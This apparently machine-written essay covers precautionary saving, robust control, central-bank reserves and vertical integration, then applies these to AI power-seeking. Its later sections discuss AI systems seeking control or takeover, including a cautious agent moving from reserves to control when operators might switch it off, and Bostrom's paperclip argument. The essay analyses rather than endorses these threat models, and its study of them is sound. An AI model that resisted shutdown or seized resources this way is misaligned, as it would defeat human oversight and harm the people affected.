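Robust control breaks down if the household distrusts its forecasts too much. In the two-period example, if k is below 1/600, the harm from ever larger cuts in average income outgrows the penalty. The worst case is then unbounded, and the household's problem has no solution. The full model has a similar breakdown point, so a modeller has to keep the consumer's distrust below it.

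The available data also limit how much distrust is reasonable. QuantEcon calculates how often someone with a given amount of data, using the best available test, would mistake the worst-case model for the best guess or the reverse. An error rate of 50% would mean the two are indistinguishable. Hansen and his co-authors suggested that a worst case is plausible if the rate is above about 20%. For the moderately distrustful consumer above, the rate is 33% with forty quarters of data and 2% with 160 quarters. By that standard, the same degree of distrust would be sensible after ten years of experience but hard to defend after forty.

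On this view, an uncertainty set should contain the models that the agent cannot yet rule out, and it should shrink as the agent learns. But maximin itself does not require an agent to shrink its set. An agent that kept its original set would go on building reserves against possibilities that the evidence had long since made unlikely.

Learning can also reduce saving more directly. Luo and Young study consumers with limited attention, who see their finances only through noisy signals and must decide how much weight to give each one. These consumers save more if they distrust their income forecasts. But if they distrust the weight they are giving to signals, they rely more on new information, become less uncertain about how much they have, and save less. They reduce their uncertainty without building a larger reserve or gaining power over anyone else.

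Luo and Young also consider an economy made up entirely of such people. Model uncertainty and limited attention together give everyone a precautionary motive to save, but they also make people spend more of any increase in income. If incomes are not growing, these two effects on total wealth cancel exactly, so the country's wealth is unchanged even though the precautionary motive raises each household's saving. If incomes are growing, total wealth may end up higher or lower.

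### Holding wealth and growing it

The households above can only store their savings or lend them at a fixed rate. Becoming much richer usually requires investing in something risky, such as shares or a business, and worst-case planning affects this decision quite differently.

The standard model of the choice is due to the economist Robert Merton. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and a risky one and decides how much to consume along the way. Biagini and Pınar (2015), in *The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor*, let her doubt her estimate of the risky asset's average return and plan for the worst average within a certain distance of it. For an investor who buys the asset, the share of wealth she puts into it is

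(lowest average return considered − interest rate) / (g × variance of the return),

where g is her relative risk aversion, as before. Once the lowest average return is no higher than the interest rate, she stays out altogether. Doubt also shrinks bets that the price will fall, so she cannot escape the problem by taking the other side.

Suppose the interest rate is 2%, she discounts the future at 4% a year, and she estimates that the risky asset has an average return of 6% with a standard deviation of 20%. The table shows the results of Biagini and Pınar's formulas for two investors. Spending is given as a share of wealth per year, and the growth column assumes that the 6% estimate is correct.

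| Average returns considered | Risky share, g = 2 | Spending, g = 2 | Average growth of wealth, g = 2 | Spending, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% only | 50% | 3.5% | +0.5% | 2% |
| 4% to 8% | 25% | 3.1% | −0.1% | 5% |
| 2% to 10% | 0% | 3.0% | −1.0% | 6% |

Doubt makes the investor with g = 2 spend less and the investor with g = 0.5 spend more. The effect reverses at g = 1, for the same reason that an unreliable reserve shrank in some cases and grew in others. Worse prospects for her investments make the first investor feel poorer, so she saves more. The second sees less point in waiting to spend.

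However, although doubt makes the first investor spend less each year, she still ends up with less wealth. If the estimate of 6% is correct, 100 units of wealth become about 116 on average after thirty years for the investor who trusts it, and about 74 for the most doubtful one. This is because worst-case reasoning also leads her to give up the risky investment that would have made her wealth grow.

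The prediction about AI agents tends to blur the difference between holding a larger reserve and acquiring resources faster. The models of income doubt give some support to its third step, that a worst-case planner will hold a larger reserve than a cautious person. It doesn't follow that the planner will acquire resources faster. Most large acquisitions can go wrong, and a planner who judges each one by its worst outcome will turn many of them down, unless the worst outcome of doing nothing is even worse.

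Research on retirement has found a similar effect. In *The impact of risk aversion and ambiguity aversion on annuity and saving*, André, Bommier and Le Grand (2022) find that people who are more averse to ambiguity hold more bonds and put less money into annuities, which pay an income for life. Someone who dies early gets little back from an annuity but can leave bonds to their heirs.

It also matters which asset people distrust. Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, confirm that a maximin investor stays out of a risky asset if she doubts its average return enough. When they let her doubt the interest rate too, they find cases where she puts everything into the risky asset. This happens, for example, if its average return is at least 6%, its standard deviation is at most 10%, g is 2, and the interest rate could be anything from 1% to 7%. She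 assumes that she would earn 1% on money in the bank and pay 7% on a loan, so she keeps nothing in the bank, borrows nothing, and puts all her wealth into the risky asset. Lin and Riedel think some investors behaved like this after the 2008 financial crisis. An agent that comes to distrust its usual reserve may therefore turn to something riskier while still planning for the worst.

### A retiree who may outlive her money

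All these investors want to consume as much as they can. *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Ambiguity Aversion* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2014) instead considers a retiree who spends a fixed amount each year and wants only to minimise the chance that her money runs out before she dies.

Her goal has a natural stopping point. If she spends 1 a year and the bank pays 2%, the interest on wealth of 50 covers her spending forever. At that level she has no reason to take any risk or accumulate more, whatever she thinks about the stock market and however averse to ambiguity she is.

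When her wealth is below 50, her choice depends on how far she trusts her estimates. Suppose she has 25, shares return 10% a year on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and she has a 4% chance of dying each year. In Bayraktar and Zhang's example, she counts as ruined when her wealth falls to 1. If she trusts the estimates, by their formulas she should put about 10 of her 25 into shares, and her chance of ruin is roughly 0.1%. The less she trusts the estimate of average returns, the less she invests.

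If she takes the fully worst-case view, she does not invest at all, because any holding of shares, however small, makes ruin more likely in at least one of her models. She leaves the 25 in the bank, where it lasts for almost 34 years, and she has a 26% chance of living longer than that. This chance is the same in every model she considers, which is why maximin favours the bank. To someone who thinks the estimates are roughly right, she seems to give up a great deal for certainty about the odds.

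The retiree's caution depends on her being mortal. Bayraktar and Zhang also solve the problem for someone who never dies, and find that she puts 12.5 of her 25 into shares. That is more than the mortal retiree invests even when she fully trusts the estimates. The immortal retiree invests the same amount however strong her ambiguity aversion is, as long as it is finite. She would be certain to run out of money if she left it in the bank, so caution gives her no reason to avoid shares.

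## Central banks that build foreign-currency reserves

A central bank builds up foreign-currency reserves so that its country can keep paying for imports and repaying foreign loans if foreigners suddenly stop lending. The Bank of Korea, for example, needs a reserve of dollars because it can create only won. Unlike a household, which saves in order to consume more later, a central bank consumes nothing itself, and in good times it may never spend its reserves.

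In 1997, several Asian countries learned how much this matters when foreign lenders abruptly withdrew their money, which economists call a sudden stop. *International Reserves Management and Capital Mobility in a Volatile World* (Aizenman, Lee and Rhee, 2004) describes how Korea's position changed over the next six years.

| | End of 1997 | End of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable reserves | $9 billion | $155 billion |
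| Reserves as a share of GDP | 3% | 30% |
| Short-term foreign debt as a share of GDP | 20% | about 10% |
| Foreign-owned Korean shares as a share of GDP | 2% | 23% |

The crisis seems to have changed which dangers Korea prepared for. Before the crisis, Korea's reserves were smaller than its short-term debt alone. By 2003 they nearly matched the combined value of its short-term debt and foreign-owned shares, which foreigners could also sell to take their money home. That year, a Bank of Korea official said the country had to prepare for a sudden outflow of "hot money".

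Korea could instead have expanded its control by forbidding foreigners to withdraw their money. Aizenman and Lee (2005), in *International Reserves*, note that a few countries tried such controls, but that within two or three years most were at least as open to foreign money as before the crisis. Korea raised its ceiling on foreign ownership of a company's shares from 26% to 55% in December 1997 and abolished it the following May. It was relying on a rescue package from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at the time, so it might not have done this otherwise.

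Korea's reserves stood at $449.26 billion at the end of November 2026, with about 86% in securities such as government and corporate bonds, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's foreign reserves rise to 449.26 bln USD in November* (2026). In October they were $443.2 billion, the ninth largest in the world, according to the Korean government's *FX reserves ranked ninth worldwide in October with USD 443.2B* (2026). Korea Pro's *South Korea’s foreign exchange reserves hit highest level in over four years* (2026) reports that the November total was the highest since April 2022. Reserves have therefore not grown since then.

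### Fear of a wrong model

Emerging economies as a group held reserves of slightly more than 10% of GDP in the mid-1990s and nearly twice that by 2009. Standard models of saving under known risk can explain such a large increase only if people are extremely risk-averse. In *The Asian Financial Crisis and international reserve accumulation*, Lee and Luk (2018) therefore use Korean data from 1965 to 2015 to examine whether distrust of forecasts explains it better.

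In their model, a planner decides for the whole country how much to consume each quarter and how much to add to reserves. The planner has quadratic utility and uses robust control, with a penalty θ for distorting the income forecast. As in the model of Hansen and his co-authors, saving data alone cannot distinguish distrust from patience. Lee and Luk separate the two in three steps:

1. They estimate how patient a trusting planner would have to be to hold the reserves that Korea held. This "effective patience" may reflect true patience, distrust or both.
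2. They test whether the estimates change at some date around the crisis, without fixing the date in advance. The data point to the fourth quarter of 1997, when Korea accepted the IMF package. The effective discount rate falls from about 7.8% a year before the break to 3.6% after it.
3. They assume that true patience stayed the same, which leaves distrust to explain the fall. To find out how much distrust there was before the crisis, they use the returns on Korean shares, because patience and distrust affect saving in the same way but affect share prices differently.

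On these assumptions, the penalty θ drops from 0.41 to 0.34, so the planner guards against a wider range of errors. The chance of mistaking the worst case for the best guess, or the reverse, falls from 25% to 19%. That is close to the 20% that Hansen and his co-authors proposed, so the planner's worst case is not far-fetched given the data.

To measure how much of the build-up this explains, Lee and Luk adjust the model so that its long-run reserves match Korea's averages, about 5% of annual GDP before the break and 22% after it. They feed in a series of income shocks that moves reserves from the first level to the second in five years. When they run the same shocks with effective patience held at its old value, reserves grow by about 24% less. Lee and Luk consider this difference substantial because they designed the exercise in a way that works against their explanation. Other causes, mainly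 changes in how income behaves, account for the remaining three quarters or so of the increase.

Even the 24% depends on strong assumptions. The model's quadratic utility excludes ordinary prudence as a cause of any of the build-up. Yet the variance of the persistent part of Korean income rose about sixfold after the break, and a prudent planner would have saved more for that reason alone. The third step also assumes that the crisis did not make policymakers more patient. And the true discount rate that Lee and Luk infer works out at about 19% a year (compared with 4% in Carroll and Toche's example), which is hard to believe of a planner acting for a whole country.

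Surveys of Korean manufacturers also fit Lee and Luk's account. The average business outlook fell from 103.6 before the break to 86.1 after it, on a scale where 100 is neutral, while the spread stayed the same. A distrustful planner shifts its forecast in this way, although managers may simply have noticed that business was worse. Thai data show a similar rise in effective patience in 1997, but Lee and Luk had too little financial data for Thailand to separate patience from distrust.

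Experience may reduce this kind of fear. Latin American countries have been through many more economic crises than Asian ones, yet they hold smaller reserves. Lee and Luk suggest that Latin American countries may have a clearer idea of how bad a crisis can get, but also mention political instability and corruption as possible reasons. But having to learn about the economy may make a planner more cautious. In an extension of the model, the planner cannot see whether a fall in income is lasting or temporary and must infer it from the data. If it distrusts its inferences, it accumulates substantially more reserves than one that trusts them.

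### What limits the hoard

Lee and Luk's planner stops accumulating reserves when the country can afford its ideal level of consumption forever, much like the retiree whose interest covered her spending. But Lee and Luk chose that ideal level themselves or fitted it to the reserves Korea held, so the model does not explain why a real central bank would stop.

A central bank can build reserves only to the extent that it can borrow foreign currency or buy what exporters earn and foreign investors bring in. Between 1998 and 2003, Korea had current account surpluses (roughly, exports minus imports) totaling $103 billion and net inflows of $56 billion into its shares and bonds. Together these slightly exceed the $146 billion increase in its reserves. Korea had run deficits before the crisis, and lenders were pulling out during it, so it could not build a reserve when it needed one most.

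Reserves also cost something to hold. If a country borrows at 5% and earns 3% on safe foreign bonds, every $100 billion of reserves costs it $2 billion a year. Aizenman and colleagues weigh this cost against the benefit in a model where larger reserves make it less likely that a partial default will set off a banking crisis. Leaving out a small term, the best level of reserves is

reserves ≈ η × (expected loss from a crisis) / (cost of holding a unit of reserves),

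where η is the percentage by which the chance of a crisis falls when reserves rise by 1%.

Suppose η is 1, so that doubling reserves halves the chance of a crisis. Suppose also that a crisis would cost 10% of GDP and has a 4% chance of happening each year when reserves are 20% of GDP. If holding reserves costs 2% of their value a year, the best level is 20% of GDP, where the expected loss and the holding cost are both 0.4% of GDP. If the holding cost were only 0.5%, the best level would double to 40% of GDP. If holding reserves cost nothing, there would be no best level, since adding more would always reduce the risk. Aizenman and colleagues report that Korea's cost of holding reserves fell significantly after the crisis, so the lower cost may explain part of the build-up.

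Everyone in this model is risk-neutral, caring only about average consumption. The country still holds reserves because they prevent losses as well as soften them. Reserves give lenders less reason to panic, but they give the country no power over those lenders, who can still leave.

The size of the danger can also limit the hoard. In one of Aizenman and Lee's examples, lenders either withdraw nothing or withdraw a known amount, and reserves cost nothing to hold. A country that holds that amount can cover the whole withdrawal and gains nothing by holding more. A country with free reserves will therefore hoard without limit only if there is always a larger danger to prepare for.

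In *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves, Net Foreign Assets, or Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Carroll and Jeanne (2009) model a country of workers who may lose their jobs for good. Each worker saves toward a buffer stock, which is finite because workers are impatient. The country's net foreign assets (what residents own abroad minus what they owe abroad) equal everyone's combined wealth minus the value of the capital within the country. With a 2.5% chance of job loss each year, net foreign assets come to 42% of GDP if new workers start with nothing, and 72% if they receive enough to match older workers' wealth relative to income. In the second case, the country would become a net debtor if the state paid workers who lost their jobs a lump sum worth more than about a year's wages.

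Carroll and Jeanne's target covers all of a country's foreign assets, not just official reserves. It also comes from households' impatience, which limits a central bank only if the bank considers what the public gives up when the bank buys foreign bonds. The planners in the other two models do so by assumption. A real central bank might be blamed for a crisis but not for the yearly cost of its reserves, which would give it a reason to hold more than the public would want.

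### Reserves as a by-product of exports

Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber (2003), in *An Essay on the Revived Bretton Woods System*, explain Asian reserves as a by-product of policies to create jobs in export industries, rather than as precautionary saving. When a country sells more abroad than it buys, demand for its currency tends to push up the exchange rate, which makes its exports more expensive. The central bank can prevent this by selling its own currency and buying dollars, which add to its reserves.

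Dooley and colleagues included Korea among the countries that do this, although its currency officially floats. They described Asia's demand for American securities as "for all practical purposes, unlimited" because these economies still had so much room to grow. In *The Revived Bretton Woods System's First Decade* (2014), they argued that the arrangement had survived the 2008 financial crisis.

A cautious country stops buying reserves once it considers them sufficient, whereas a country promoting exports keeps buying for as long as its currency would otherwise rise, however large its reserves are. Export promotion can also harm trading partners directly by taking sales from their producers.

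Aizenman and Lee compared the export-promotion and precautionary explanations using data on about 50 countries from 1980 to 2000. They measured export promotion by past export growth and by a price level out of line with the country's income. They measured precaution by openness to foreign capital and by indicators for the years after the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. The export variables often had a statistically detectable effect, but its size was "close to zero". By contrast, the crisis indicators account for about five percentage points of the rise in China's reserves from 10% of GDP in 1994 to about 16% at the end of the 1990s.

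This is decent evidence that export promotion was not the main cause before 2000, but it is weaker than it looks because an indicator for the years after 1997 picks up any change in emerging economies at that time, including new enthusiasm for exports. The price measure is also awkward. Aizenman and Lee count high prices with large reserves as the sign of export promotion, but a country that succeeded in keeping its currency cheap would have low prices and large reserves. Their data also end before most of the accumulation that Dooley and colleagues set out to explain.

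The Korean evidence is mixed in a similar way. Between 1998 and 2003, each extra dollar of current account surplus went with about 75 cents of extra reserves, as expected if reserves were a by-product of exports. But a cautious central bank would also have bought its dollars from exporters, so the pattern fits both motives. When Aizenman and colleagues tried to explain the level of reserves, the surplus had no significant effect, while short-term debt and foreign-owned shares did. That favours precaution, though they had only 22 quarters of data from after the crisis. They also concede that the two motives may be impossible to tell apart without better evidence.

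The size of a country's reserves therefore reveals little about why it built them. A patient planner, a distrustful planner and an exporter holding down its currency could all hold the same amount. Some changes in the total also involve no motive. Xinhua attributes Korea's $6.1 billion increase in November 2026 to investment income and foreign-currency deposits by financial institutions, neither of which implies that the Bank of Korea had become more worried. Identifying the motive requires looking at other behaviour, such as whether reserves rise when the country becomes more exposed to withdrawals and whether the central bank is willing to spend them in a crisis.

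### When neighbours hoard too

A country's need for reserves may also depend on how much its neighbours hold. *Large Hoarding of International Reserves and the Emerging Global Economic Architecture* raises the possibility of competitive hoarding among countries that rely on exports. If one of them buys dollars to keep its currency cheap, its rivals lose sales unless they do the same. They may all end up with larger reserves and no advantage over one another, as when countries devalue their currencies in turn. China might win this contest because of its size and because it can offset the side effects of its purchases more cheaply.

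Cautious countries can fall into the same pattern without competing for exports. Suppose there is an 8% chance each year that nervous lenders abandon one of two similar countries. If they do, each country's chance of being abandoned equals the other's share of their combined reserves, so the country with smaller reserves is at greater risk. As before, a crisis costs 10% of GDP and reserves cost 2% a year to hold.

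Each country then does best to hold reserves of 10% of GDP if the other does, and each has a 4% chance of a crisis. If only one cut its reserves to 5%, it would save 0.1% of GDP a year in holding costs, but its chance of a crisis would rise to 5.3%, adding 0.13% of GDP to its expected losses. If both cut their reserves to 5%, each would save the 0.1% and still face a 4% chance, so together they hold too much even though each is acting sensibly.

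The example is extreme because reserves in it only redirect the crisis from one country to the other. In the model of Aizenman and colleagues, reserves make a crisis less likely, and a country that holds more does not harm its neighbours. How much hoarding is excessive depends on which effect is stronger, and the evidence does not settle that. Aizenman and Lee found that reserves rose relative to the money supply in Asia but not in Latin America after the Asian crisis, and in Latin America but not in Asia after the Mexican crisis. Countries would show this pattern if they were trying to keep up with their neighbours, but also if a nearby crisis led them to conclude that they faced the same danger.

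Competitive hoarding also shows that a hedge can hurt others. Each country in the example makes the other less safe by adding to its own reserves, even though it takes nothing from the other and gains no say over its decisions. They could agree to hold 5% each, but either would then gain by quietly going back up to about 9%.

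## Companies that stockpile, sign contracts or buy the supplier

A company that worries about a supplier can hold a reserve against the danger, but often it can also buy the supplier and control the source of the danger. Households and central banks rarely have that second option. A central bank, for example, cannot buy the foreign lenders it worries about.

The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that a typical supply chain suffers a disruption of a month or longer every 3.7 years, and that losses over a decade come to about 42% of one year's profits, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute.

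Suppose a company makes pumps and buys all its valves from one factory. It could protect itself in several ways.

| Measure | Main cost | What it protects against | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of valves | Storage, and money tied up in parts | Stoppages no longer than the stock lasts | None, unless valves are scarce |
| Cash | Returns the money could have earned elsewhere | Lost income, but not the lack of valves | None |
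| Second supplier | Smaller orders at higher prices | Trouble at one factory, but not a general shortage | The first supplier loses bargaining power |
| Long-term contract | Less freedom to change plans | Price rises and sales to higher bidders | Binds both sides, by agreement |
| Insurance | Premiums above the average loss | Losses that the policy covers | Binds the insurer, by agreement |
| Buying the factory | The price, and running an unfamiliar business | Refusals, disputes and favours to other customers, but not fires | The factory takes orders, and its other customers may lose supply |

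Everything in the table except the purchase is a hedge, although adding a second supplier weakens the first one's position. Buying the factory is control expansion, because the company can then decide what the factory makes and whom it serves. It is a mild form because the owners agree to sell and are paid, though the factory's other customers have no say.

### How far a reserve replaces ownership

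Suppose the pump company loses 100 for each week without valves, and storing a week's supply costs 5 a year. Each year there is a 25% chance that deliveries stop, and a stoppage that has lasted any number of weeks has an 80% chance of lasting another. Storing valves for the nth week of a stoppage is then worthwhile if

100 × 0.25 × 0.8^(n−1) > 5.

The left side is 5.2 for the eighth week and 4.2 for the ninth, so the company stores eight weeks' supply. Without stock, stoppages would cost it 125 a year on average. With eight weeks' supply, it pays 40 for storage and still loses 21 a year to long stoppages, for a total of 61.

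Now suppose half of all stoppages come from disputes and half from fires and floods, so that owning the factory would halve the chance of a stoppage. If the company could not store valves, ownership would save it 62.5 a year. Because it can store them, ownership would let it cut its stock to five weeks and its total cost to about 45.5, a saving of only 15.5. Being able to store valves therefore reduces the saving from ownership by about three quarters.

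If the company instead uses maximin and thinks deliveries might stop for a whole year, it stores 52 weeks' supply, at a cost of 260 a year. It would pay nothing for the factory if a fire could also stop deliveries for a year, because ownership would make the worst case less likely but no less bad. If ownership removed every stoppage the company considers possible, the company would pay up to 260 a year for the factory. Worst-case planning can therefore make control either much more attractive or worthless, depending on whether control eliminates the worst case.

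### When uncertainty leads to ownership

Vertical integration is one firm's ownership of successive stages of production. Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, asked why firms would integrate if they could use competitive markets at no cost. He answered that contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not settle what each side must do in every circumstance.

If nothing ever changed, he argued, a single contract would serve as well as a merger. But if the pump company redesigns its pumps every few years, a long contract cannot list every future design, and each gap gives one side a chance to bargain for more. Short contracts let the parties adapt, but a factory with only one year of guaranteed orders will hesitate to buy specialised machines. The factory that wins the first contract also gains experience that its rivals lack, so the pump company may have no real alternative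 when the contract ends. If the pump company owns the factory, it can avoid much of this by giving the factory instructions.

Williamson thought that arguments for integration based on reliable supply usually depend on contracts being incomplete. He rejected the common argument that a firm should integrate because a small supplier might be too poor to pay damages for breaking its contract. He thought this was a reason to avoid small suppliers, since a large, diversified supplier may pool risks better than a firm that makes its own parts.

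Arrow (1975), in *Vertical Integration and Communication*, emphasised information instead. A firm that is unsure how much of an input will be available has reason to own a producer of it, because ownership helps the firm learn about supply. Arrow concluded that even an initially competitive industry will tend to become less competitive.

*Vertical Integration in Competitive Markets under Uncertainty* (Carlton, 1979) considers markets in which badly set prices can prevent a worthwhile sale. A firm that owns its supplier is guaranteed the goods but may have to take goods it does not want, which limits how much it should own. Suppose a valve from the company's own factory costs 60 whether or not the company needs it, and a valve from the market costs 100 but is bought only when needed. Owning the capacity to make one more valve then saves money only if the company will need that valve more than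 60% of the time. The company should therefore own enough capacity for the orders it can count on and buy the rest from the market.

A recent model brings several of these choices together. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2026), in *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies*, what happens depends mainly on how much it costs a supplier to set up:

- If setting up is cheap, several suppliers compete and the buyer shops around.
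- If it costs somewhat more, the buyer pays part of the cost so that there are two independent suppliers, because competition prevents costly standoffs over terms.
- If it costs more still, there is only one supplier. The buyer takes control if its own preferred use of the supplier's plant is likely to be the most profitable, and otherwise leaves the supplier independent.

The paper illustrates the model with General Motors. Before 1919 the company bought car bodies from several firms, helped by a large industry that already made bodies for horse-drawn carriages. When demand for closed cars required big new plants, General Motors signed a ten-year contract with one supplier, Fisher Body. The two then argued because General Motors wanted the plants beside its assembly lines, while Fisher sometimes preferred places that suited its other customers. In 1926, after a dispute over whether to build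 a very large plant in Flint or Detroit, General Motors took Fisher over.

Everyone in this model is risk-neutral. The buyer takes control because bargaining sometimes fails, and would do so even without a dislike of uncertainty. Buying a supplier is therefore poor evidence that a firm is cautious, just as holding large reserves is poor evidence that a central bank fears a crisis.

### Who bears the cost

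*Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance* (Bolton and Whinston, 1993) shows that when an input is scarce, vertical integration eases the integrating firm's worries about supply but may make other firms' worries worse.

Suppose two pump companies each need 100 valves a year, and the only factory makes 220 in a normal year and 120 in a bad one. If the factory splits a bad year's output equally, each company gets 60. If one company owns the factory and serves itself first, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. That company could instead have covered its shortfall of 40 by storing the factory's spare output from two normal years, which would have left its rival with 60.

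Competition law restricts the purchase of suppliers. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and in 2022 Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. The commission feared that Nvidia would use its control of Arm's technology against rivals that depended on it. Such laws make it harder for companies to gain control of a supplier, but they also reduce the need for control by keeping suppliers independent. A company that can choose among several suppliers and enforce its contracts in court can usually manage with some stock and a backup supplier.

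### What companies do when supply becomes riskier

In *Supply Chain Risk*, Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang (2023) analysed about 200,000 earnings calls held by 8,000 US-listed companies between 2002 and 2020. They measured how often phrases about supply chains came within ten words of terms such as "risk" or "uncertainty", then tracked what each company did in the next year.

Companies that reported more risk hedged by adding suppliers. An increase in reported risk from the median to the 95th percentile was associated with 3.6% more suppliers. Most of the new suppliers were nearby or leaders in their industries, and companies kept their suppliers on other continents.

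They were also more likely to merge with or acquire other firms. A one-standard-deviation rise in risk increased the yearly chance of a deal involving a firm in a supplying industry by 5.9%, from 10.0% to about 10.6%, and the chance of one involving a firm in a customer industry by 8.1%, from 7.2% to about 7.8%. Companies short of finance responded less, which suggests that some of them would have bought more if they could have afforded it.

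Managers might talk about supply risk to justify a purchase they already want to make. Ersahin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of a company's risk that they could predict from the risk its suppliers reported. The effects were much larger, at 25.6% for suppliers' industries and 31.6% for customers'. The first would raise the chance of a deal with a supplying industry to about 12.6% a year, so most companies would still make no such deal. These larger estimates assume that suppliers' troubles affect mergers only by making their customers more uncertain, but a supplier in trouble may also be cheap to buy.

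Uncertainty mattered more than bad news in vertical mergers. Ersahin and colleagues found no link between these mergers and how negatively companies spoke about their supply chains. This fits a precautionary motive, although the uncertainty may also have made incomplete contracts more troublesome, as Williamson's theory implies.

Securing inputs is probably not the main reason that firms own their suppliers, however. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) found that about half of the upstream plants in American goods-producing industries reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm. The paper proposes that common ownership mostly helps firms share intangible inputs. Firms may have kept some of these plants as a fallback for emergencies, but it would be surprising if that were true of all of them.

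Companies can also gain access to suppliers by buying one of their customers. Cen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring Supplier Networks*, find that American firms acquire domestic companies that import similar goods from different countries, especially when the acquirer's own international supply is risky. The acquirer starts buying from the target's foreign suppliers, which remain independent, and its supply-chain risk falls. For the acquirer, this works like diversification. But the target's rivals lose access to those suppliers, so the purchase can leave other firms less secure even though the acquirer doesn't take control of any supplier.

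### Three meanings of power

The pump company's options also fit the distinction that Levinstein and Rushing draw for AI between controlling resources and having robust plans. In full, they describe three kinds of power:

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work and decisions. The owner of the only valve factory has some of it.
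- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal whatever happens. A stock of valves gives the pump company this kind of power, though it would be useless to a bakery.
- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals. Cash provides it. The concept is meant for observers who do not know what an agent wants and must guess which resources it will gather.

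An AI agent with a distant goal cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, so it can be expected to seek goal-robust power, much as a traveller carries money for a taxi. There are exceptions, such as an agent that prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

Whether that calls for control over resources depends on the agent's goal, abilities and starting position. Money helps with many projects, but not with becoming a Catholic monk. A car helps a commuter arrive on time only if the commuter can drive. An AI system without a body might prefer to have people around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder than the alternatives.

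Control also takes time and effort away from other things. Levinstein and Rushing describe a mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up years of research to become rich. An AI system that wants to calculate the digits of pi could seize chip factories, but it might do better to make sure an economy exists that can produce chips, improve them and recover from disasters.

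This last example is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI system might help such an economy along or might decide that it can be sure of the economy only by running it. Levinstein and Rushing say that goal robust power, taken to the limit, means getting what you want "come what may", which an agent cannot do while other people are able to stop it. A reserve may be enough for an agent that is content to survive ordinary surprises, but robustness comes much closer to control if the agent's uncertainty set includes determined opposition from people.

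They think an AI system could find control attractive for reasons besides fear of people. It might also fear a rival system that people could build, or need large amounts of a raw material that people need too. Some other project could also harm people as a side effect, much as developing land harms animals.

### Whether more power is always better

Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He represents this ignorance by giving the agent a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance.

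He first shows why power is useful. If one option leaves open everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If an option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He says money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, but only with considerable idealisation. Most actual choices open some possibilities and close others.

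When that happens, there may be no general answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses a simple example with three outcomes. Under option A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other two are then equally likely. Under option B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| Agent's values for the three outcomes | Best result under A | Best result under B |
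|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that likes two of the outcomes and dreads the third prefers A, which protects it from that one, while an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, which makes that outcome more likely. We would need to know more about how a random agent's goals were generated to say which option it would probably choose.

Knowing that an agent is cautious provides some of the missing information. An agent that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes resembles the first agent in the table, so we would expect it to seek protection rather than the means to reach an ideal result. We still couldn't predict whether it would use a hedge or control, since either might prevent those outcomes.

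Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, so the ranking problem disappears. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, but an agent may not seek such power if the attempt is risky. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. The agent will accept at most a 10% chance of failure if its present prospects are worth 0.9, and up to 70% if they are worth 0.3.

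Tarsney therefore expects his results to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and requires sacrifices. He also notes that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. For example, in a group of friends who would each agree to any pizza topping, everyone has complete power over the order. When people want different things and will not give way, they must compete for power, at least in part. He leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

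### From holding reserves to taking control

The economics of supply and these two accounts of power suggest when a cautious agent would go beyond a reserve. It has the strongest reason to do so when all of the following hold:

1. No reserve that it can afford covers the danger. Stored valves cover a strike, but no stock covers an operator's decision to switch an agent off.
2. It has no good substitute and cannot rely on an agreement. A second supplier or an enforceable contract would often be enough.
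3. Control would remove the danger that matters to it. Owning a factory ends disputes with its managers but does not prevent floods.
4. It expects the attempt to succeed, or has little to lose if it fails. The law, competitors and the cost of running what it acquires all count against trying.

Some of these conditions may hold more often for AI agents than for companies. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue a supplier that breaks them, which usually makes buying the supplier unnecessary. An AI system has no legal standing to do any of this for itself, so it may lack these alternatives unless people provide some equivalent. A more capable agent is also more likely to succeed.

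Worst-case planning has mixed effects on the last condition. It discourages a system from trying to take control if the attempt could lead people to shut it down, just as it discourages risky investments. But if the system thinks people might shut it down anyway, that threat does little to deter it.

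## An AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips

The pump company stopped at eight weeks' supply of valves because storing a ninth week's supply would have cost more than it saved. An AI agent that loses nothing by gathering more resources may have no such stopping point, however small its task. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes this argument about a factory AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips and then stop.

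A fixed number looks like an easy way to restrain an AI that would otherwise turn everything into paperclips. Bostrom thinks it fails:

1. The agent has only its sensors and memory to tell it whether a million paperclips exist.
2. A sensible agent never puts the chance that it has failed at exactly zero. It may have miscounted, or some paperclips may be defective.
3. Another count, or a few more paperclips, makes failure slightly less likely.
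4. The agent cares about nothing else, so it always prefers another count to stopping.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom told the same story about 32 paperclips, but there the agent keeps testing only if this has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility.

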